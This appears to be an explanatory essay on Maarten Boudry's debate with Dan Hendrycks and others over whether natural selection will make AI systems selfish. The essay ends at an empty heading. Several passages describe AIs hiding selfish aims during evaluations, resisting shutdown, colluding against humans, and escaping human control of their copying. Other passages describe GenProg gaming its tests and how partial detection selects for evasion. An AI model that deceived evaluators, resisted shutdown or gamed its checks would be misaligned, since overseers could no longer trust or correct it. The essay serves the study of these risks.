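# Maarten Boudry's critique of evolutionary arguments for AI catastrophe

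## Boudry and the evolutionary argument he answers

Maarten Boudry is a Belgian philosopher of science who disputes the claim that natural selection, acting on competing AI systems, will make them selfish and dangerous to people. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued for that claim in detail in 2023. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered him in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, and Boudry has continued the criticism in essays and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

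Maarten Boudry came to AI late in his career. His early publications deal with pseudoscience, especially creationism and Freudian psychoanalysis, and the devices that shield such belief systems from refutation. He edited *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013) with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. Boudry was the first holder of the Etienne Vermeersch Chair of Critical Thinking at Ghent University. In *What Does AI Want?*, a July 2026 essay on his Substack, he mentioned that he had left academia "for the time being".

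A second line of his research, on cultural evolution, is more directly relevant to AI. In papers from 2018 and 2019, he treated some ideas as parasites of the mind, and with Steije Hofhuis he analyzed witch persecutions in Darwinian terms. So he already accepted that selection can act on things other than organisms.

His popular writing defends growth and technology against predictions of collapse. In *Knack* in February 2019 he called nuclear energy the only way to meet the climate targets, and in *De Standaard* in November 2020 he urged Belgium to scrap its nuclear phase-out law. According to the website Human Progress, another of his essays argues that calls for degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of economies to save the planet, threaten to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The site also carries his *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. In *Het verraad aan de verlichting*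 (2025), "The betrayal of the Enlightenment", he calls for a new progress movement, and the prologue is titled "Progressives against progress". In *Filosoof Maarten Boudry*, an interview for the Dutch site Wynia's Week, Asselman (2025) lists postmodernism, a "tyranny of victimhood" and what Boudry calls the Great Green Upheaval among the book's targets.

None of the Dutch columns that Boudry lists up to November 2021 has a title that plainly concerns AI. The closest is a piece he wrote with Friederich in *Knack* on 20 April 2020 about why humanity should insure itself against existential risks. Although he disliked doom-mongering, he evidently took some catastrophic risks seriously.

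Friederich, a German philosopher at the University of Groningen who has published on AI safety, is the more worried of the two. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), an essay about their joint paper, Boudry recalls that they had spent years trying to persuade each other. Boudry was calm because he assumed that selfishness could arise only, or at least most plausibly, through natural selection, and that nobody was putting AI through it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had publicly offered the same reassurance. Then Boudry read a paper by Hendrycks, which he describes as the kind "that seems to confirm your worst fears". Hendrycks accepts the link between selection and selfishness but says that AI is already going through selection.

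### Natural selection and its conditions

Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more copies of themselves than others. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention).

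Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses infanticide among lions as an example. Males often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and he cites an estimate that infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so males that kill cubs mate more often and leave more sons. If males differ in this tendency and sons inherit it, it spreads even if no lion intends this, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

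He also leans on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · d) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and d is the amount by which its copies differ from it. The first term measures selection, or whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures any bias in the copying. In an invented example with the lions, half the males are killers (z = 1) who leave three sons each, half are gentle (z = 0) and leave one each, and every son is exactly like his father. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of sons is 2, so the share of killers rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters.

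The formula doesn't refer to genes or life, so philosophers call natural selection "substrate-neutral". Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree with Hendrycks that it is. They also trace the idea of evolving machines to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would hold supremacy over the world. Many such forecasts assumed that evolution progresses towards perfection. Boudry and Friederich credit Hendrycks with dropping that assumption and working from a rigorous definition.

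Hendrycks's usual example of this kind of evolution is the web browser. Browsers differ, each version builds on the last, and users decide which ones spread. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft's replacement runs on the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome. Car designs, languages and legal systems also evolve in this sense, but he does not think they threaten anyone with extinction. Car designs are not agents, and political parties cannot exist without people. AI agents worry him because they can act for themselves, may eventually not need people, and compete with humans for the same roles.

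### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues from two premises, that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both hold, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He calls his illustrative story speculative and far from certain, but he regards selfish AIs as the default outcome if nobody intervenes.

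He thinks Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. He expects many AIs rather than one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and groups of varied systems make better decisions than a single system. Retention needs only some similarity between one generation and the next. Developers provide it when they adapt an old model, copy a rival's design, or reuse an architecture or a dataset to train a new model from scratch. Fitness differs because people adopt some systems and drop others.

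Competition then drives the process. A firm lets an AI draft its advertisements, finds over a year that checking them catches no errors, and stops checking to save money. Later it gives the AI an open-ended goal instead of detailed instructions, along with a bank account and the power to hire. Firms that hold back fall behind. Companies also loosen the limits they set. One tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better on average, and other companies copy it. Competition between states is harsher. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war without them. They might rationally decide to use the weapons.

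He offers the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was far harder to understand. Large language models developed abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted. This history shows that developers have traded transparency for performance, but not that the systems have become more selfish, except in a very broad sense of the word.

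Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to describe an AI whose behaviour tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His definition covers an AI that automates a job and leaves a worker unemployed, and one that helps people build AIs that perform better but are harder to interpret. A great deal of successful software would also meet this definition, and most of it doesn't threaten humanity. The catastrophic conclusion depends on a stronger kind of selfishness, in which a system treats its own survival or copying as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want.

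One way to get from the weak sense to the strong one is what Hendrycks calls fitness convergence. If some AIs can rewrite their own values, he argues, those that come to care about propagation above all else will outcompete those with other concerns, until the survivors care only about propagation. This differs from instrumental convergence, the better-known thesis that agents with almost any goal will seek survival and resources as means to that goal. Fitness convergence also makes Hendrycks sceptical of the single fanatical machine in older accounts of AI risk. He points out that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would not be very fit among rivals without that obsession.

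Some of the traits he expects to spread are benign. His list begins with usefulness to the customer, followed by the mere appearance of usefulness, resistance to deactivation, and the pursuit of power. An AI embedded in a company's daily operations is inconvenient to switch off, so the company keeps it and drops a competitor that is easier to remove.

Hendrycks thinks developers will find deception the hardest trait to breed out. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Such a test selects for the ability to pass it. An AI able to recognise an evaluation could behave well throughout it, and the evaluators would then keep and copy the system they meant to catch. Hendrycks adds that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many people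 with such inclinations restrain them when they might be caught.

But nature also produces cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and worker ants give up reproduction. Hendrycks argues that none of the mechanisms behind such behaviour will protect humans once AIs are far more capable. Reciprocity is worthwhile only while the other party has something to offer, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks reverses the inequality, but this does not affect his point.) Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, so kin selection would make AIs loyal to one another. Group selection favours cooperation within groups and hostility between them, and a group of AIs gains nothing by admitting members, such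 as humans, who slow it down.

The remaining hope is that very intelligent systems will reason their way to morality. Hendrycks says this depends on three assumptions: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knows them will act on them. He is unwilling to rely on all three being true. For example, an AI convinced that it ought to maximise total pleasure might decide that digital minds use the available energy better than people do.

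Speed makes all of this more urgent. Evolutionary change depends on the number of generations, and AI could go through several generations in a few minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. By his figures, hardware already runs at least a million times faster than neurons, so one second of human thought would correspond to about 11 days for a machine.

In an appendix, Hendrycks anticipates the obvious objection that people choose which AIs to build, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. He argues that a developer who selects against selfishness may end up with a less competitive product, and somebody else will sell the more competitive one. Once a system is released, people come to depend on it, and withdrawing it becomes as impractical as redesigning the internet from scratch. Above all, competition limits developers' choices, because they pick whatever keeps them in business.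 On this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", and the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development resembles the domestication of animals, and they begin by redrawing that distinction.

Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks overlooks this when he holds that, because the conditions guarantee natural selection, only its intensity remains in question. In the lion example, the covariance was positive because of a fact about lionesses. For AIs, the corresponding facts concern customers, managers, generals and regulators. Hendrycks's claim that these people will end up rewarding selfishness rests entirely on his arguments about competition and deception, not on Lewontin's conditions.

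### Remedies, and the demand for a model

Hendrycks thinks the outcome could be avoided, and he proposes several imperfect safeguards, reasoning that one will usually catch what another misses. Developers could train an AI to consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain and vote. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them, and use other neural networks to inspect the agent's internals for hidden plans. Cooperative AIs could join forces against any AI that tries to seize power, which he calls an AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes, though he concedes that they might collude against humans instead. Governments could license AI systems the way aviation authorities approve aircraft.

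His closing recommendations are more political. He wants more safety research, no rights for AIs for several decades, no AIs built with the capacity to suffer, and cooperation among companies and states on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. The call for cooperation follows most directly from his diagnosis, because if competition drives the selection, a safer model from one laboratory changes little while its rivals continue as before.

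The economist Tyler Cowen was unpersuaded. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, he gave Hendrycks's probability of doom as above 80 per cent and asked why someone so alarmed had not built a formal model, since such models are common in both evolutionary biology and economics. He said that any such model should include two things. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie rewards to results when the employer cannot monitor all the work. If AIs are indifferent to risk, Cowen suggests, such contracts might work as well as full supervision. If they dislike risk they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether people will stop investing in them. He was also unimpressed by two of Hendrycks's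 anecdotes about perverse incentives: a Parisian dog that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi that led people to breed them. Cowen thought the cobra story was probably false.

Cowen's complaint about the missing model is fair. In the terms of the Price equation, he wants to know the sign and size of the covariance between selfishness and copying when customers do much of the copying. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect a positive sign but no way to estimate the size. Cowen is less fair about pleasing the user, which Hendrycks himself puts first on his list of traits that spread. A model would have to show how often AIs seem useful without being useful, and how quickly buyers notice. Cowen's point about contracts is limited, as he partly concedes with "at least for some while". A contract disciplines an agent only as long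 as the employer can judge the results and withhold something the agent wants, and Hendrycks expects both conditions to fail as AIs grow more capable.

Hendrycks has since repeated the argument in much the same form. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, draws heavily on the earlier paper and calls it an "unfortunate truth" that AIs will be fitter than humans. His course slides, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024), use bolder wording. Their headline claim is that advanced AIs "will be selfish", though the outline beneath it says only that natural selection "may be" a dominant force. Hendrycks appears not to have answered Boudry and Friederich in print.

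## Boudry and Friederich's reply: AI is bred, not wild

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. But they argue that the conditions are so minimal that very different processes meet them, and that only some of these processes tend to produce selfishness.

To sort these processes, they turn to the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) examines cases that short verbal summaries such as Lewontin's handle poorly, including populations in which individuals of different ages live side by side. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he replaced the division between populations that meet the conditions and those that don't with a "Darwinian space", which has an axis for each property that affects how selection works. Textbook cases occupy one region, and marginal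 cases lie further away. The marginal cases include slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations; empires, which expand without producing identifiable offspring; and most computer viruses, which spread but do not mutate.

AI development is some way from a textbook case of natural selection, which needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate for complex organisms of at most about one per ten billion base pairs copied. A computer can copy a model's file exactly, so new variants will rarely come from copying errors. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variants will come from designers instead, and complain that Hendrycks gives no clear answer. This is a little unfair, since he describes companies customising their agents and AIs editing their own code.

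AI systems also differ from animals in their ancestry. Animals inherit their traits from one or two parents, and their lineages form a branching tree. AI developers borrow from rivals and from older systems, especially when companies publish their models, so AI lineages merge as well as branch. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" under these conditions. Bacteria are a difficult case for that claim because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, they often pass genes to bacteria other than their offspring. Antibiotic resistance spreads partly in this way.

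Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Engineers can do this because they partly understand what they are building and can predict the effect of a change. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference. It can guide both which variants appear and which survive. They give more weight to its influence on survival, since a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides which animals have offspring. Foresight is also the only one of these differences that bears directly on selfishness, because we can't tell from tangled ancestry or large steps whether the survivors will be docile.

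### A shift in meaning

Lewontin's conditions don't specify why one variant leaves more copies than another. It could be because of a drought or because a dog breeder prefers it. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a semantic shift. He establishes that AIs undergo natural selection in this minimal sense, which includes breeding, but then applies generalisations from wild nature, such as "Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behavior". These hold only for blind selection, where no agent with foresight decides which variants reproduce.

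Blind selection favours selfishness because an animal that protects itself and gathers resources leaves more descendants in almost any environment. Biologists understand the exceptions well, such as insects that die defending a hive. But this reasoning does not hold when somebody else decides which animals reproduce.

Hendrycks defended ignoring the distinction between natural and artificial selection, quoting Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". Boudry and Friederich agree as far as Lewontin's conditions are concerned. They think whether breeding counts as natural selection is only a question of wording, provided that nobody changes the definition halfway through an argument. But they say the distinction "makes all the difference" for predicting the character of future AIs.

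Boudry and Friederich are right about the short, two-premise version of Hendrycks's argument. But in his appendix, Hendrycks argues that competition leaves human selectors so little freedom that their choices amount to natural selection anyway. That claim about markets and armies needs a separate answer.

### What dogs show about AI

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select deliberately, then discussed people who favour certain animals without any plan, and only then turned to nature. Boudry and Friederich think deliberate breeding is the right comparison for AI. Biologists still argue over what domestication is, as *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'* (Spengler and Oliveira, 2025) illustrates. Boudry and Friederich use a common criterion, under which animals are domesticated if humans decide which of them breed, and go feral if they escape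 that control. House cats are at best half domesticated by this criterion, because most of them choose their own mates.

Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They differ in temperament, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But owners put down dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding. To reverse the figures in the lion example, suppose half the dogs in a population bite (z = 1) and leave one puppy each, while the gentle half (z = 0) leave three. The covariance in the Price equation is now −0.5, and the share of biters falls from a half to a quarter. The formula is the same and selection is just as strong as for the lions, but it favours gentleness.

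Boudry and Friederich then apply the test to AI. People decide which systems to launch, change or abandon, even when developers use genetic algorithms, which breed solutions to a problem inside a computer. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects a system that failed to do what people want to "be severely unfit and soon die out". In his 2025 essay, Boudry adds that companies rush to retrain a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, and that some models have become so cautious that customers find them boring.

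Animals also have wild instincts that breeders cannot fully remove. In a shorter version of the essay for Human Progress, Boudry pointed out that after thousands of years of domestication, cattle still kick and bleat when distressed. AI has no wild ancestors, so he thinks developers can aim for systems without "even a hint of a self-preservation instinct".

The dog example shows that a contest for survival can favour docility. Whether it will for AI depends on what the people choosing AIs reward. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about dogs, noting that some owners want fighting dogs and breeders supply them. As Boudry later wrote in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

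For the same reason, domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe. An army could select the AIs that are best at finding and killing enemy soldiers, and those AIs would be fully domesticated because humans would control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich compare them to the American Bully XL, a dog that can endanger its own owner.

### Selfish genes and selfish machines

Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins used the metaphor of genes scheming to spread themselves, and such genes can build altruistic animals. Hendrycks takes a similar "information-centered view". He explains that a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because the queen and the other workers share much of that information.

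Boudry and Friederich reply that anyone can describe domesticated animals in the same way. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels "manipulate" people into copying them by producing floppy ears and soft fur. This description is not strictly false, but it doesn't make the spaniel selfish, and it adds nothing because the breeder's taste already explains the ears. Talking about genes this way is useful mainly when no intentional agent does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich call an individual AI selfish only in the strong sense, meaning that its own survival is an unconditional goal.

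This removes many of Hendrycks's examples. He counts an AI as selfish if it is so charming that people object to switching it off, or if it makes its users addicted. On Boudry and Friederich's account, such an AI has been bred, like a cocker spaniel, and is not selfish. Boudry accepts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that the users are still addicted, and he compares AI selected for engagement with cigarettes designed to be as addictive as possible. He blames the harm on the people who profit from it. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but even if the reply on selfishness succeeds, many of the harms Hendrycks lists could still happen.

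### Competition and safety

Boudry and Friederich concede that a market can produce results none of its participants intended. So even if every developer chooses with foresight, competition might still lead to dangerous AIs. They test this possibility against two older technologies.

Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Engineers learned more physics and improved their methods, governments regulated, and passengers wanted safe flights. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now ranks among the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, even counting all its accidents, although critics once predicted that operators would cut costs until reactors became more dangerous. The critics also feared that civilian programmes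 would spread nuclear weapons. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this happened in some early cases, but governments have also used help with civilian reactors as leverage to keep countries from seeking the bomb.

These cases refute the general claim that competition always erodes safety, but Hendrycks never quite made that claim. He himself cites aviation, where American deaths fell by 95 per cent in twenty years, as a reason to regulate AI in the same way. He adds that aviation rules "are written in blood", meaning that regulators learned from crashes. Regulators can learn this way only if accidents are small enough to survive, and Hendrycks wants AI rules in place before the first disaster.

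The nuclear case also supports Boudry less than it seems to. In his 2025 essay he attributes the steady improvement in safety mainly to public fear of radiation, and he considers the resulting regulation excessive. If so, fear and heavy regulation made reactors safe while operators competed, and someone who wants AI to follow the same path should want some of both. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge the condition, writing that competition need not erode safety provided that consumer demand, strict rules and liability shape the selection. But airline passengers have a strong reason to demand safety because they are on board when a plane crashes. The buyer of an AI system may not be the person it harms, and in that case the buyer's preferences do less to make it safe.

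States care less about consumers, but Boudry argues that even hostile governments would not want an AI that ignores its makers' aims. He is right, but Hendrycks's commanders did not want one either. They accepted the risk because they expected to lose the war otherwise.

Boudry and Friederich name two reasons why AI might be harder to regulate than planes or reactors. The first is that AI has so many uses. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known failures such as loss of coolant, and weapons inspectors on uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing. But AI could cause a catastrophe through engineered bioweapons, through extreme concentration of power, through systems that seize computing resources, or in ways nobody has thought of. They answer that a technology with many uses will face many kinds of tests and rules, imposed by people with some foresight. They admit that regulation may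 fail to make such a technology safe, but they see no reason why it would favour instinctive selfishness.

The other is opacity. Engineers understand a reactor, but they cannot follow most of what happens inside a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about DNA, and that plant scientists still bombard seeds with radiation and keep whatever mutants they like. AI development may be returning to that older style of engineering. Boudry made the same point about dog breeders in July 2026.

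Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that potato breeders repeatedly ended up with poisonous plants after a dormant gene became active again. They maintain that humans are still doing the selecting even when they can't see the underlying mechanism, but people who select for visible traits can also get hidden ones. A potato breeder soon discovers the problem, because a potato doesn't behave differently when someone examines it. Hendrycks similarly notes that radiation from a nuclear accident may spread, but it isn't "strategizing against our efforts" to contain it. An AI might strategize against such efforts. Boudry and Friederich don't include this difference in their list of disanalogies, but discuss it separately as an objection about deception.

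### Is the deception objection circular?

A chess program does not know what it is or how its makers trained it, and calling it selfish is a figure of speech. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls such knowledge situational awareness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have it, because those systems will be more powerful. Such a system could be selfish in the full sense. It could also work out which traits its human selectors want and pretend to have them, which AI researchers call scheming or deceptive alignment.

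Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is nearly circular. An AI hides selfish motives only if it already has them, so the hiding cannot explain where they came from. For selfishness to evolve by natural selection, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. An AI might become deceptive in some other way and cause a catastrophe, but natural selection would not be the cause, which they admit would be "a small consolation".

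The charge succeeds against anyone who uses scheming to explain the origin of selfishness, but Hendrycks can avoid it. He suggests that in a large population, a few AIs may happen to be able to deceive their operators. People are less likely to switch those AIs off, so the trait becomes more common. This is ordinary Darwinian reasoning, in which a trait arises through variation and then spreads through selection.

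How far hidden selfishness would spread is less clear. Suppose a developer tests 100 variants, of which 90 are docile, eight are openly selfish, and two are selfish but behave well during tests. The developer discards the eight, and the share of secretly selfish variants rises from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. Running the test again changes nothing, because the docile variants pass it just as reliably. The secretly selfish variants gain on them only if hidden selfishness is profitable after release, for example because an agent earns more by breaking rules undetected. Hendrycks's argument therefore requires hidden selfishness to be profitable as well as hard to detect. But designers cannot select against a trait they cannot see, and Boudry and Friederich do not explain how designers would detect this one.

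In July 2026 Boudry took a stronger position, arguing that deception requires an interest that it serves. If a moth's markings fool predators, he argued, the genes behind them become more common, but a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If detection makes deceptive behaviour less likely to persist in the next generation, then escaping detection helps it persist.

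### Feral AI, and AI that breeds itself

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on what would happen if humans lost control of AI reproduction. AIs that copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, would be feral. If the copies also varied, blind selection could favour those best at surviving, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. Boudry and Friederich call this a grave danger and conclude that humans must always control which systems get copied.

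Their illustration comes from Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* (2015). In "Robotic Park", an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by walling off ten thousand square miles of jungle around a robot factory. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners program its 3-D printers to make their offspring. People design the whole contest for a purpose, and they give up control only when they let the winners decide what to print. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that somebody will stage a tournament like this, or that AIs will go feral through human error.

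Writing the paper brought Boudry's and Friederich's views closer together. According to Boudry, Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AIs, though he still worries about other catastrophes. Boudry says he himself takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before. By 2026 he thought it plausible that some AIs would eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, but he did not expect this to end the world.

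A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral is not the same as wild, and Boudry accepted the correction. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than bite one, because humans shaped their ancestors. Feral AIs might likewise keep some of their docility. But blind selection would start to work against that docility as soon as it became a disadvantage, and if AI generations pass as quickly as Hendrycks expects, it might not last long.

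Boudry and Friederich end the paper by speculating that natural selection is losing its influence over life on Earth. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and both have largely escaped the famine and early death through which natural selection works. Culture has changed in a similar way. People once inherited languages and legal systems that nobody had designed, and now they codify and revise them, a process that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "de-Darwinizing". Boudry and Friederich extend the trend to machines, asking why a superintelligent AI would rely on clumsy trial and error when it could design its own successors.

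This is the weakest part of the argument if the aim is to reassure. Selection by an AI with foresight would not be blind, but it would not be under human control either. The dog example worked because the breeders were human and the outcome depended on what they wanted. Once AIs do the breeding, it depends on what the AIs want. Boudry and Friederich agree that people should take such scenarios seriously, and they say that blind selection would not be the main concern in them. Still, they present the retreat of natural selection as pulling "in exactly the opposite direction" to Hendrycks's forecast, when it may also end in humans losing control. They use the figure of 96 per cent twice, here as a sign that natural selection is in retreat and on their first page as a measure of human dominance over other species. Both points apply to cattle, which have escaped natural selection but are controlled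 by humans, who decide when they die.

Foresight might not end blind selection anyway. Several rival AIs could each plan their successors carefully while competition determined which lineages survived, and none of them would have planned the overall result. *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether even one fully autonomous AI could keep its own evolution in check, since its code and hardware would constantly change and it would have to track and correct all its own effects on the world. A commenter objects that this argument would prove too much, since it seems to imply that no such AI could hold any stable preference except for its own survival. If the commenter is right, a dominant AI could keep whatever goals it started with, and those goals would determine how it treated people.

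## Whether humans still decide which AI systems get copied

Boudry and Friederich's reply holds only while people control AI reproduction. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that this control may not last. Müller studies virus evolution at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, and Steels founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist, wrote a book with John Maynard Smith about the rare transitions in which evolution produced new forms of heredity and new kinds of individual. The three think AI could bring about another such transition.

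Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write about "evolvable AI", which the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* describes as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and blind selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also do not claim that AI has already left human control. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they note that AI systems still depend on people for maintenance and that companies' deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

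Their classic example of an ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray wrote more than thirty years ago. Ray filled part of a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied themselves faster spread first, followed by parasites that used other programs to reproduce, then by hosts with immunity and parasites of the parasites. Ray had not specified any of this. Tierra is good evidence that blind selection among programs produces cheating and exploitation, which Boudry accepts. But Ray started with a program built to copy itself, and AI companies don't, so Tierra can't show how likely their products are to end up in such an ecosystem.

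A more recent case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 to improve itself without the limits of a fixed, human-designed architecture (gonzoml, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests (fixing software bugs and solving coding exercises) and the tests largely determine which agents get copied and modified.

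Boudry is right about the criteria, but no person inspects each agent before the machine copies it. A breeder who notices that a fast dog also bites can decide not to breed from it, but a program that ranks agents only by speed will keep a fast agent whatever else it does. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes two cases in which people set the tests but did not want the results. Both involved GenProg, a system that evolved repairs for faulty software. When a test checked only that a program's output was in sorted order, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. In another experiment, it produced a program that deleted the file of correct answers, after which every program got a perfect score.

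The two sides also disagree about borrowed code. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when lineages merge. Müller and his co-authors compare such borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other species, and expect it to speed up evolution. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks explains their reasoning that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find and add the code without waiting for a lucky mutation.

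### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. One reason is that many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can copy and modify the models. Users, hobbyists and competitors then affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that domestication was rarely centralised either. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and breeds through separate and often unconscious choices. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish.

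That works for traits that breeders disagree about. But most users want a system that costs less and refuses fewer requests, and a shared preference can change the whole population. With many breeders, some will also be careless or malicious. One bad dog breeder has little effect on dogs as a whole, but one person who releases a self-copying agent might start blind selection.

Selection also continues after an AI system is released. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform then selects for engagement, and a criminal selects for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies, as he does about addictive AI, that these are still human choices and not blind evolution. He is right, but selecting for evasion is unusual because it weakens the tools that everyone else uses to select.

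Their main objection is that developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which narrows the intelligence gap that keeps people in control, whereas breeders selected animals for traits such as fur or milk, which did not help the animals escape. Boudry answers that chess programs now far surpass the best grandmasters and are no harder to control, because intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. But greater intelligence could make an AI harder to control even if it created no new motives. If somebody has bred a system for a harmful purpose, a more capable version will be harder to detect and stop. Chess programs don't test this, because skill at chess doesn't help a program evade its operator.

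### How much detection is enough

Suppose, in an invented example, that a harmful trait lets an AI system leave more copies by a fraction s, and that in each generation people detect and remove a share d of the systems that carry it. If copying is exact and people never remove a harmless system by mistake, the odds of finding the trait (carriers divided by non-carriers) change each generation by the factor

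(1 + s)(1 − d)

The trait spreads only if this factor is greater than 1. With s at 10 per cent, the break-even value of d, the share of carriers that people remove, is about 9.1 per cent. If people remove 20 per cent of carriers, the factor is 0.88 and the odds shrink by 12 per cent per generation. If they remove 5 per cent, the factor is 1.045 and the odds grow by 4.5 per cent.

At that last rate, a trait that starts in one system in a thousand takes about 157 generations to reach half the population. This would take 39 years with four model releases a year, giving people many chances to notice, but less than a week with agents that copied themselves every hour.

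Boudry mainly disputes whether s is positive. He thinks customers and regulators penalise harmful traits, which would make s negative, and that companies retrain models that misbehave, which would make d high. Hendrycks expects competition to keep s positive and to make companies reluctant to remove a profitable system. Müller and his co-authors add that later users can make s positive again after a company has made it negative, and that d will fall as systems become more capable. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody reliably does the retraining or removal that d measures.

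They also argue that any containment less than 100 per cent effective will select for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because removing 20 per cent of carriers is enough to make the trait decline. But if a few carriers hide so well that people catch only 5 per cent of them, the same programme will eliminate the others while these spread. Detection therefore has to stay above break-even for the carriers that are hardest to catch, and people may not know that those exist.

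### The exchange in PNAS

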